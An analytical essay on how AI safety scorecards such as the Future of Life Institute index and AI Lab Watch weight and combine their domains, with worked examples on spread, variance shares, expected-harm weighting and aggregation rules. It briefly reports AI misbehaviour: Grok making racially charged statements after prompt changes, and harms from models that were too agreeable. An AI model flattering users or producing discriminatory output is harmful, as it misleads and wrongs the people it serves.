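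It also makes some letters very sensitive to the weights. Let *w* be the weight on existential safety in December 2025, with the rest split evenly among the other five domains. Anthropic averaged 2.964 on those five and scored 1.22 on existential safety. OpenAI averaged 2.572 and scored 1.00. Their composites are:

- Anthropic: 2.964(1 − *w*) + 1.22*w* = 2.964 − 1.744*w*
- OpenAI: 2.572(1 − *w*) + 1.00*w* = 2.572 − 1.572*w*

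With *w* at FLI's 16.7%, Anthropic and OpenAI both get a C+. Anthropic would get a B- (2.7) if *w* were 15.1% or less, and OpenAI would drop to a C if *w* were above 17.3%. A weight of 15% would have given Anthropic a B- and OpenAI a C+, while a weight of 18% would have given Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C.

### Domains in which companies score alike

A domain can separate two companies only if their scores in it differ. It can add at most its weight multiplied by the difference between its highest and lowest scores to the gap between any two companies. The table below shows this maximum for each domain, using the July 2025 scores on AI Lab Watch. Its last two columns break down Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind, first as published and then with the scores rescaled so that every domain has the same spread.

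| Domain | Weight | Lowest and highest score | Largest possible gap | Anthropic's lead, as published | Anthropic's lead, equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 0–44% | 11.88 | +4.05 | +0.232 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2–8% | 1.26 | −1.05 | −0.507 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 0–68% | 9.52 | +1.68 | +0.072 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0–12% | 1.44 | +0.96 | +0.230 |
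| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0–5% | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.127 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 0–35% | 2.80 | +1.76 | +0.119 |
| Planning | 6% | 0–26% | 1.56 | −0.72 | −0.076 |
| **Total** | 100% | | | **+6.44** | **−0.057** |

Scheming risk prevention had the second-largest weight, but it could separate companies by only 0.21 × (8 − 2) = 1.26 points. Safety research had two thirds of that weight but could separate them by 0.14 × 68 = 9.52 points. Even planning, with a weight of 6%, could make more difference than scheming risk prevention.

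Stein-Perlman's 21% weight still determines how much a company's total would rise if it improved at scheming prevention. If Anthropic had raised its score there from 3% to 50%, its total would have gone up by 0.21 × 47 = 9.9 points. Explaining why one company currently ranks above another requires looking at the spread of scores as well as the weight.

Much the same is true of FLI's existential safety domain. In December 2025 its scores ran from 0.00 to 1.22, so it could separate two companies by at most 1.22 / 6 = 0.20 points. Information sharing scores ran from 0.85 to 3.74, so that domain could separate them by at most 2.89 / 6 = 0.48. Among the leading companies, Anthropic was 0.60 points ahead of Google DeepMind. Information sharing accounted for 1.46 / 6 = 0.24 of that lead and existential safety for 0.07 / 6 = 0.01.

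The July 2025 figures are similar, with 0.17 for existential safety and 0.62 for information sharing. For July 2026, FLI published only letter grades, which give only bounds on the gaps. Existential safety grades ranged from F to D+, so the largest gap was at most 1.69 / 6 = 0.28. Information sharing grades ranged from D- to B+, so the largest gap was at least (3.30 − 0.99) / 6 = 0.38.

So existential safety, the domain that alarmed the reviewers most, contributed little to the ranking, because the reviewers thought all the companies were doing badly. Including it in December 2025 still lowered every company's score, by between 0.15 points (Meta) and 0.29 (Anthropic) compared with the company's average over the other five domains. That affects the letter grades and supports FLI's message that no company is adequately prepared.

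The same can happen with individual indicators. No company ran human uplift trials, which test whether a model helps people do harm, on the flagship models in the July 2026 edition. That indicator could lower every company's risk assessment grade but could not separate any two companies. A year earlier, Anthropic had been the only company to run such a trial, and the panel had praised it for that.

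A standard way to correct for unequal spread is to standardise the scores, by subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. On AI Lab Watch the standard deviation was 2.07 points for scheming prevention and 23.24 for safety research. Standardising would therefore make a point for scheming prevention count about eleven times as much as before, relative to a point for safety research.

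In the last column of the table, Google DeepMind's five-point lead on scheming becomes 0.21 × 5 / 2.07 = 0.507. This is more than Anthropic's leads on risk assessment, safety research and information sharing combined, and Google DeepMind comes out narrowly ahead overall. Standardising is hardly an improvement here, because it makes the difference between scores of 3% and 8% the most important one in the comparison. Both scores mean that a company has done very little, and the difference between them rests on one person's judgement calls.

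Standardised scores also lose their absolute meaning. An FLI grade of D for existential safety shows that a company is doing badly, while a standardised score would show only whether it is doing better or worse than its competitors. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) points out that standardised scores are also harder to compare between editions when the averages and standard deviations change over time.

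### Weights as rates of exchange

Most people read a weight as a statement of importance, and the organisations that set weights usually intend them that way. Munda and Nardo show that in a weighted average a weight means something else. Their proof is short. Let a company's composite score be

*I* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is a domain score and each *w* its weight. Suppose the company loses one point in domain *j* and gains *t* points in domain *r*. Its composite changes by −*w*ⱼ + *w*ᵣ*t*, which is zero when

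*t* = *w*ⱼ / *w*ᵣ

The ratio of two weights is therefore the number of points in one domain that make up for the loss of a point in the other, and it is the same for every company at every level of performance. AI Lab Watch gives scheming prevention a weight of 21 and safety research a weight of 14, so 1.5 points for research make up for each point lost for scheming prevention. Anthropic could have lost all 3 of its points for scheming prevention and made up for them with 4.5 more points for research.

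The rate at which a composite score trades one domain against another depends on the units each is measured in. If FLI multiplied its information sharing scores by 25, to put them on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, it would have to divide that domain's weight by 25 relative to the others to keep the same ranking, even though information sharing would be just as important as before. Munda and Nardo give the example of a sustainability index in which one percentage point of protected species offsets 100 million euros of national income. If the index switches to income per person, the same trade might be one point against 100 euros, so the weights have to change even though nobody values protected species any differently.

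FLI grades all six of its domains with the same letters, but this only partly makes their scores comparable, because reviewers may require more progress for a point in one domain than in another. If they graded existential safety more leniently, so that the best company got a B instead of a D, the same real differences between companies would produce larger gaps in points, and the domain would have more effect on the ranking even though its weight stayed at one sixth.

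Munda and Nardo advise setting weights by asking people directly about trade-offs, such as how many points of information sharing would make up for losing one point of existential safety. Weighting six domains takes five such answers, plus the rule that the weights add up to one. They admit that this is much harder than asking people how important each domain is. It also requires exact scores, and a panel's letter grades are not exact.

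Munda and Nardo say an organisation that wants its weights to express importance should stop averaging. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, describes an alternative that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. This method compares companies in pairs and gives each domain's whole weight to whichever company scores higher. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind would get 21 + 12 + 6 = 39% of the weight against Anthropic, and Anthropic would get the other 61%. Scheming prevention would count for its full 21%, but the method would ignore how large each lead was.

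### Measuring influence

Paruolo and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a domain matters in an existing composite. They ask how much less the composite scores would vary, on average, if one could hold that domain's score fixed. With *y* for the composite and *x* for the domain score, the measure is

*S* = Var(E[*y* | *x*]) / Var(*y*)

Here E[*y* | *x*] is the average composite among companies with a given domain score, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. *S* is 0 if companies with different domain scores have the same composite on average, and 1 if the domain score predicts the composite perfectly. When the relationship is a straight line, *S* equals the squared correlation between the domain and the composite.

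When the domains are unrelated to each other, a domain's *S* is its squared weight times its variance, divided by the sum of the same products for all domains. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to research, teaching and administration, where research scores have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. The formula gives research 7/9 of the influence, or 78%, and teaching and administration 1/9 each, although the paper prints a smaller figure for the last two.

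Gaps of this size occur in real indices. The Sustainable Society Index, which covered 151 countries, gave two of its five domains equal weights of 2/7. Paruolo and colleagues found that holding one of them constant would remove about two thirds of the variance in the countries' scores, while holding the other constant would remove less than a tenth. This happened because countries with high scores in some domains tended to have low scores in others, so the domains partly cancelled out. In a 2008 ranking of universities, Saltelli and colleagues found that employers' opinions had a weight of 10% but 24% of the influence, while the ratio of staff to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the influence.

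Changing the weights often can't give each part of an index its intended importance. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do this for five indices. For four of them, the only solutions gave at least one part a negative weight, which would penalise a country or university for doing well on it.

The same kind of analysis is possible for FLI's December 2025 scores, although eight companies are too few for the curve-fitting that Paruolo and colleagues use. The table below therefore gives the straight-line version of *S*. It also gives an older measure that splits the composite's variance into shares that add up to 100%. Paruolo and colleagues trace this measure to the psychometric work of Stanley and Wang.

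| Domain | Stated weight | Largest possible gap | Share of variance | *S* (squared correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 16.7% | 0.36 | 22.8% | 0.97 |
| Safety frameworks | 16.7% | 0.35 | 19.7% | 0.83 |
| Information sharing | 16.7% | 0.48 | 19.1% | 0.77 |
| Governance | 16.7% | 0.29 | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| Existential safety | 16.7% | 0.20 | 11.6% | 0.91 |
| Current harms | 16.7% | 0.31 | 11.0% | 0.58 |

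The share for existential safety is calculated by multiplying each company's distance from the average in that domain by its distance from the average six-domain total, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances of the totals. The products add up to 13.62 and the squared distances to 117.39, so the share is 13.62 / 117.39 = 11.6%. The squared distances within the domain add up to 1.736, so the squared correlation between the domain score and the total is 13.62² / (1.736 × 117.39) = 0.91.

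By share of variance, risk assessment had about twice the influence of existential safety or current harms. *S* measures how closely a domain's scores track the final result, so it can be high even for a domain that does little to determine that result. Existential safety ranks above information sharing on *S*, although leaving out existential safety changes nothing. It ranks higher because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the highest scores for existential safety and also did well elsewhere. A company's existential safety score is therefore a good guide to its overall score, even though it contributes few of the points.

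Paruolo and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2009 Human Development Index. Its four indicators had weights from 11% to 33% but nearly equal values of *S*, because countries that did well on one tended to do well on all. In such cases, they write, the weights are "little more than cosmetic". That description also fits the effect of FLI's weights on the gap between the top three companies and the rest.

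It doesn't hold among the other five companies, whose scores were close together and whose strengths differed. Repeating the calculation for those five alone gives current harms a share of −0.712 / 0.917 = −78%. The minus sign means that doing better on current harms went with a lower place overall within this group. xAI came fourth with the lowest score in the domain, and DeepSeek came seventh with the highest of the five. Paruolo and colleagues object to the older measure because it can produce negative shares like this one, which make no sense as portions of a whole.

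## The value judgements behind the weights

The Future of Life Institute gives current harms and existential safety a sixth of its grade each. Stein-Perlman gave current harms no weight, and SaferAI scores only companies' plans for catastrophic risk. Which choice is right depends on how likely and how bad each harm is, how much companies can do about it, and whether harm is the only thing a scorecard should measure, so better evidence about the companies wouldn't settle it.

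### Weights from expected harm

Suppose the purpose of a scorecard is to rank companies by how much harm their practices prevent. The weight of a domain then depends on four estimates:

- *p*, the probability of the harm over some period
- *s*, its severity if it happens
- *r*, the share of the harm that the best company practice would prevent
- *q*, how reliably the score reflects what a company does

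A company whose practice rates *x* out of 100 prevents an expected harm of *p* × *s* × *r* × *x*/100, so each point of practice is worth *psr*/100. But scores are imperfect evidence of practice. If a company that scores one point higher is on average only *q* points better in practice, a point on the scorecard is worth only *q* times as much. The weight should therefore be proportional to the product of all four estimates:

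*w* ∝ *p* × *s* × *r* × *q*

This example uses two domains and invented figures for the next ten years. Severity is measured in deaths, or in other harm that the person setting the weights considers equally bad.

| Domain | *p* | *s* | *r* | *q* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 100% | 1 million | 30% | 0.6 | 180,000 |
| Catastrophic risk | 1% | 1 billion | 10% | 0.3 | 300,000 |

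Catastrophic risk gets a weight of 300,000 / 480,000 = 62.5%. Changing only its probability gives very different weights:

| Probability of catastrophe | Weight on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 1% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 89.3% |
| 25% | 97.7% |

Raising *p* from 0.1% to 1% moves most of the weight from one domain to the other. Measuring current harms perfectly, which would raise *q* from 0.6 to 1 in that domain, would only lower the weight on catastrophic risk from 62.5% to 50%. Probability has the largest effect because *r* and *q* can't exceed 1, while informed people's estimates of *p* differ by a factor of hundreds.

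The upper rows of the table are no more unusual than the lower ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction at 5%. According to FLI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. Others consider the risk purely hypothetical. These estimates cover different outcomes and periods, but no shared definition would bring them close together.

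Averaging different estimates does little to settle the weight, because the result depends on what is averaged. Someone who finds 0.01%, 1% and 25% equally plausible could average the probabilities, which gives 8.7% and a weight of 93.5%. Averaging the three weights instead gives 54%, and resembles a vote in that each estimate's weight counts equally. The first method is correct for minimising expected harm, and its result depends almost entirely on the highest estimate.

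*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, collected some of the estimates that the formula requires. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts estimated how likely each level of harm was over the next five years under two scenarios. One scenario assumed that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These answers supply *p* and *s* together. The difference between the scenarios gives some idea of *r*, but for society's efforts as a whole rather than one company's. Choosing five years also leaves out any catastrophe that the experts expect later.

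### Putting catastrophic risk first

Max Tegmark, a cofounder of FLI, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the possibility of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) quotes both as examples of the view she opposes.

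Scale is the obvious argument for this position, and it largely determines the weights in the example above. The argument is stronger if severity includes people who would otherwise have lived in the future, as longtermists believe it should. With a trillion lives at stake instead of a billion, even a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would get 94% of the weight. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who wanted less talk of AI doomsday, argues from risk management that a large enough danger deserves attention even at a low probability.

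A separate argument, based on timing, doesn't need enormous numbers. Courts and regulators can respond after a biased hiring tool has done damage, but nobody can respond after an extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down opposing arguments about AI risk into their premises, records a version of this argument in which people tend to act only on immediate crises, which would be too late in this case.

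The weak point is the assumption that the scores in this domain track something that reduces the risk. FLI's July 2026 reviewers had doubts about the main technical approaches. One criticised reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". One judged alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended, inadequate as a primary strategy, because some of the worst harms so far involved models that were too agreeable. If specialists can't agree on which practices work, *r* and *q* may both be very small. Their product could plausibly fall from 0.03, its value in the example, to 0.0036, about an eighth of that. At a 5% probability of catastrophe, current harms would then deserve equal weight.

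### Putting documented harms first

The editors of *Nature* argued in 2023 that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. As Hoes and Gilardi summarise this criticism, talk of extinction distracts from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

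In the formula, documented harms have a probability of 1, and researchers know more about what causes them and what helps. Silva also disputes how people estimate severity. Her examples of harm include a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care and language models that show covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. She argues that whether people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on whose harm it is rather than on its severity. Someone who accepts this would distrust any severity figure from a small, unrepresentative group of experts.

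Silva points out that most frontier safety frameworks contain no threshold for discrimination, however widespread it is. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. A scorecard that grades only these frameworks will tend to give discrimination very little weight, whatever formula it uses.

FLI has a domain for current harms but concedes that the domain probably understates them. The domain relies heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment". FLI says that harms such as psychosis, wrongful deaths, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental damage go well beyond what benchmarks capture. Under the formula, poor measurement is a reason to lower a domain's weight until its indicators improve.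 Advocates for the people affected could fairly object that this penalises them for the lack of research.

Current harms and existential catastrophe may also be connected. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe could build up gradually, as smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. If so, work on current harms also lowers the probability of catastrophe, and the weight of the current harms domain should reflect both effects.

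### Does one concern crowd out the other?

The weights in a scorecard add up to 100%, so raising one domain's weight means lowering another's. Whether attention in the real world is limited in the same way is an empirical question. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses the term "distraction argument" for the claim that concern about unlikely disasters uses up talent, money and attention that could go to people whom AI is already harming.

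Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about existential risk, other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such effect.

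That is good evidence about what readers think shortly after seeing a headline, but weak evidence about ministers, funders or a company's safety team, whose time and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, listing agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at politics and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. One of its examples is California, whose governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other present-day problems while debate about existential risk was growing.

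Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. These counts can't rule out that ethics research would have grown faster without competition from safety research. But much of the growth in safety research was not directly about catastrophe, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

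In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a struggle between AI safety and AI ethics over scarce attention and funding. But they found that 95.4% of the 3,555 safety and ethics papers they examined did not engage substantially with the other field, and only 32 papers set out to discredit it.

No one seems to have measured whether a company that works harder on one domain of a scorecard neglects another, which is the kind of crowding out that matters most for choosing weights. On present evidence, the fear that catastrophic risk distracts from present-day harms is a weak reason to cut its weight, but there is also no reason to think that present-day harms will get enough attention on their own.

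### Concerns with no common measure

The discussion so far assumes that a wrongful arrest and a share of an extinction can be measured in the same unit. Some people reject this. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that certain goods have no common measure, and that someone who would put a price on a friendship doesn't understand what friendship is. On a similar view, companies owe each person fair treatment, and better tests for biological weapons can't make up for treating someone unfairly.

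The split between AI safety and AI ethics research gives this position some support. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethicists treat it as a problem of justice. More data wouldn't settle how many points of control equal a point of justice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems but want it to leave room for disagreements that can't be resolved.

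Trade-offs between risk domains are unavoidable, which is the usual defence of weighting, but this doesn't justify a fixed set of weights. A company with fifty safety staff has to divide them between fairness and biological risk, and the division implies a rate of exchange, even if nobody writes it down. That rate may depend on the state of each domain. Someone might move staff from fairness to biosecurity when fairness is in good shape but refuse when it is in a terrible state, whereas a weighted average applies the same rate in both cases.

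### Governance and transparency as ends or as evidence

Governance and information sharing make up a third of FLI's grade, although a whistleblowing policy is not a harm that the formula can assign a value to. Giving such things weight can be justified in several ways.

They may prevent harm directly. An employee who can safely report a dangerous shortcut might stop a release, and FLI defends its incident-reporting indicator by arguing that companies can learn from each other's failures. They may also be evidence about practices that outsiders can't see. One can also argue that the public has a right to know what these companies are doing, even if that knowledge prevents no harm.

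Whether transparency is valued as evidence or as a right affects how its weight should change over time. If it matters only as evidence about other domains, its weight should be large while those domains are hard to observe and shrink as direct tests improve, but better testing doesn't reduce the value of openness if it is a right. Scoring transparency as evidence and also scoring the practices it reveals can count those practices twice.

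Disclosure is unreliable evidence of safety. FLI says it is difficult to tell a company with poor transparency from one with poor safety. An open company can also be mistaken for a safe one. xAI gets credit for openness because it publishes many of its system prompts, the standing instructions for its Grok models. It began doing so after two unauthorised changes to those instructions in 2025, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. In July 2026, xAI got a D for information sharing and an F for current harms.

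Giving weight to governance and transparency may be easier to defend to a divided audience than giving weight to any particular harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers share concerns about transparency and inadequate governance.

### Are equal weights neutral?

FLI does not explain in its methodology why it weights its six domains equally. People often defend equal weights as a way to avoid taking sides, and the best evidence for a similar claim comes from psychology.

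In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared expert predictions with simple formulas. In one of his data sets, judges predicted the marks of graduate students at the University of Illinois. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual marks. A formula that put the same information on a common scale and weighted each item equally reached 0.60. Weights fitted to one part of the data and tested on the rest reached 0.57.

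Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data, a problem equal weights avoid. When the items tend to rise and fall together, most sets of positive weights also give similar results, so choosing weights precisely gains little. Dawes concluded that the important skill is choosing the right items and knowing whether each counts for or against. A defender of FLI could similarly argue that experts know roughly which safety practices are good but nobody knows their relative importance, so any attempt at precise weights would add noise or personal bias. Equal weights also make it harder for a publisher to adjust the formula in favour of a company it likes.

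This is a serious defence of equal weights, but it doesn't make them neutral. Dawes could check his formulas against students' marks, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a safety score against, so the claim that equal weights predict well is untested here. Dawes also standardised his items, and FLI doesn't. In another of his data sets, on psychiatric diagnosis, fitted weights clearly beat equal ones.

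Equal weights also imply a belief about the size of the risks. With the invented figures used earlier, current harms and catastrophic risk deserve equal weight only if the probability of catastrophe is 0.6%. FLI's risk assessment and safety frameworks domains are also mostly about catastrophic risk. Counting them with existential safety gives catastrophic risk three times the weight of current harms, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Other assumptions would give other probabilities, but every set of weights implies some combination of beliefs. Even someone with no opinion about the domains would need a reason to divide safety into these six, because under equal weights the boundaries between domains affect how much each risk counts.

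Equal weights are a reasonable starting point for a publisher that can't justify anything better. They need the same scrutiny as any other choice.

### The dispute over AI Lab Watch

People who agree that extreme risks come first can still disagree about weights. When Stein-Perlman launched the first version of AI Lab Watch in 2024, Dan Hendrycks was one of its sharpest critics. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

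Hendrycks objected that the site claimed to cover extreme risks but was mostly about rogue AI, systems that escape human control. Biological risk seemed to count for less. In the training section, a company could get twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check) as for red teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave). Hendrycks thought red teaming was easier to assess, and that the site rewarded scalable oversight in three separate categories. He compared the criterion to checking whether a company had the right feel for effective altruism, a movement many extreme-risk researchers belong to. He also noted that the site gave Meta little credit for publishing dozens of papers it called alignment research.

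Hendrycks thought the scorecard should also award points for having a chief risk officer and for how companies behave towards legislation. His organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and he had found some companies much more hostile to it than others. The security scores seemed reversed to him, since large technology companies have far more experience protecting their systems than start-ups do. Overall, he found the scorecard too quirky to put social pressure on companies.

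Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and partly agreed with it. He said he disputed some of the facts but did not list them. On legislation, he offered to link to a good account of companies' lobbying and perhaps defer to it. When another reader raised the point about security, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, agreed that Google's was probably better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but said it was hard to find objective criteria that could show this from public information.

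In the same discussion he said that a scorecard built for public attention would have more widely acceptable criteria, less focus on existential risk, a credible organisation behind it and recognised experts doing the scoring. He expected someone else to produce one soon. FLI's first index, which appeared that December, fits the description fairly well. So the narrow focus was partly deliberate, and broader weights would have served a different audience.

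In May 2025 Stein-Perlman replaced the scorecard with one he had written from scratch. The new home page openly stated his worry about existential catastrophe, which answers the complaint that the scorecard presented a particular view as a general one. The weights still favoured the same concern, with scheming well above misuse, and no domain was devoted to lobbying or internal governance. On AI Lab Watch, he called the weights largely judgement calls and endorsed "the words more than the numbers", which leaves a critic like Hendrycks with little to argue against. If Stein-Perlman had published his estimates of probability and of how much each practice helps, readers could have seen where they disagreed with him.

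### Scoring a signature and a survey response

Two of the ten information sharing indicators in FLI's July 2026 index depend on how companies respond to outside requests. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The other is whether the company answered FLI's survey. If reviewers weight the ten indicators evenly, these two make up 3.3% of the overall grade, more than the 2.8% for trials of whether a model helps people do harm.

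FLI argues that endorsing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint and strengthens precautionary norms, especially when its leaders sign. For someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger, a company's willingness to stop matters more than almost anything else about it. But a company could sincerely believe that a ban would fail and leave the field to less careful developers. It would then lose points on this indicator for its view on policy, regardless of its safety practices.

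The results also suggest that a signature is poor evidence of practice. Peng Zhang of Z.ai was the only chief executive who had signed, and FLI's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The indicator would be easier to defend in a separate domain for policy positions, where readers who disagree with FLI could ignore it.

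The survey is different, because the answers contain information that reviewers can't get elsewhere. A company that responds can therefore gain once for responding and again in any domain where its answers help. The five companies that responded in 2026 took the top five places. Better companies may be more willing to answer, so this doesn't show that responding raised their grades. But xAI, which had answered in every earlier edition, didn't respond in 2026 and fell from fourth to seventh.

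FLI explains in its grading sheet why the statement matters, but not why the survey does. Using the survey answers as evidence is easy to justify, but giving companies separate credit for answering rewards them for cooperating with the grader. FLI could drop that indicator without losing any of the information in the answers.

### Asking people for weights

Publishers who don't want to rely on their own judgement can ask other people how to weight the domains. The OECD handbook covers several methods for this, including budget allocation, pairwise comparison and public opinion. None of the AI scorecards appears to have used any of these methods to set its domain weights.

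**Point allocation** is the simplest method. Each expert divides 100 points among the domains, and the organiser averages the results. It is quick and easy to explain, but people tend to start from an even split and adjust too little. In experiments published in 1988, Martin Weber and colleagues found that people also give a topic more points in total when it appears as two items instead of one. Dividing existential safety into "control" and "strategy" would probably raise its weight even if nobody's opinion changed.

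**Pairwise comparison** asks how much more important one domain is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Six domains require 15 comparisons. In the best-known version, Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, a calculation turns the answers into weights and checks them for consistency. Suppose an expert rates catastrophic risk 3 times as important as current harms and 5 times as important as transparency, and current harms twice as important as transparency. A simple way to get the weights is to multiply each domain's three ratios, including 1 for itself, and take the cube root:

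- Catastrophic risk: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.47
- Current harms: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.87
- Transparency: (1/5 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.46

Dividing by the total gives weights of 65%, 23% and 12%. The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent, since 3 × 2 is 6 and the expert said 5. A larger problem is that the numbers often stand for phrases. On Saaty's scale a 3 means "moderately more important", and an expert who agrees with those words may not intend a ratio of three to one.

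With both methods, experts usually judge importance in the abstract rather than trade-offs between points. **Swing weighting** addresses this by having the expert imagine a company with the worst score in every domain and choose the domain they would most like to raise to the best score. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the expert rates the other swings against it.

In the December 2025 FLI scores, the best and worst companies were 2.89 points apart for information sharing but only 1.22 apart for existential safety. Suppose an expert rates the importance of moving from the worst score to the best at 100 for information sharing and 50 for existential safety. Dividing each rating by the size of the gap gives a weight per grade point of 100 / 2.89 = 34.6 for information sharing and 50 / 1.22 = 41.0 for existential safety. Between these two domains, existential safety should therefore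 get 54% of the weight, but an organiser who skipped the division would give it 33%.

Swing weighting takes more effort and requires experts to imagine companies that don't exist. Experts also tend to pay too little attention to the size of the swing, so the method only reduces the problem. They often answer with round numbers such as 50, which is another sign of limited precision.

**Public surveys** can use any of these questions, or they can use conjoint analysis, which infers weights from people's choices between pairs of imaginary companies. Surveys give a say to people who bear the risks, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the third experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm, but rated the impact of the two about equally. A survey about likelihood would therefore give more weight to immediate harms,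 while one about impact would weight the two about equally. The experiments also showed that reading five headlines can shift some of these ratings, so recent news could affect the weights.

A sensible approach would be to ask specialists how likely different outcomes are and which practices work, and to ask the public how bad those outcomes would be. Expertise in machine learning doesn't make someone an authority on how to compare discrimination with a small risk of disaster. Even the answers to factual questions depend on who is asked. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about. This excludes uninformed guesses, but people often specialise in a risk because they already think it is serious.

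## Whether strength in one domain can offset weakness in another

The rule for combining scores determines whether a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Compensatory rules allow this, but under non-compensatory rules, some weaknesses count against a company however well it does elsewhere.

All four AI scorecards average their domain scores, so a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. Changing only the aggregation rule, while keeping the domains equally weighted, shows how much the composite scores depend on that rule.

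### Adding scores

With *n* equally weighted domains, the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

*A* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

With equal weights, a one-point gain in one domain always offsets a one-point loss in another, whether the loss is from 90 to 89 or from 1 to 0.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a score of 0 for risk assessment, because it lacked even basic documentation of testing for critical risks. xAI still came fourth of seven companies, ahead of Meta:

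| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.23 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 1.23 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

Meta's leads in three domains total 1.00 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.25 points. xAI's leads in governance and information sharing total 1.00 + 1.30 = 2.30 points, so its composite score was (2.30 − 1.25) / 6 = 0.175 points higher. Part of xAI's credit for information sharing came from publishing its system prompts. Someone who reads the composite as a measure of safety might reasonably ask why publishing prompts should make up for not testing a model.

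The OECD handbook gives an example in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although they would be very different places to live. According to the handbook, an average is appropriate only if the trade-off between any two indicators does not depend on the others. This condition fails for some acidifying pollutants, which laboratory experiments found damage plants much more in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

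Averaging domain scores assumes that an improvement in one domain is worth the same regardless of how a company scores in the others. This assumption probably fails for AI companies. For example, better tests for dangerous capabilities are worth more if managers have to act on the results than if they can ignore them.

### Multiplying scores

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root:

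*G* = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 now gets 21^(1/4) = 2.14, while the other still gets 6. Offsetting remains possible but becomes harder as a score falls. If a company loses one point in domain *j*, the number of points it needs in domain *r* to make up for it is

*t* = *x*ᵣ / (*x*ⱼ − 1)

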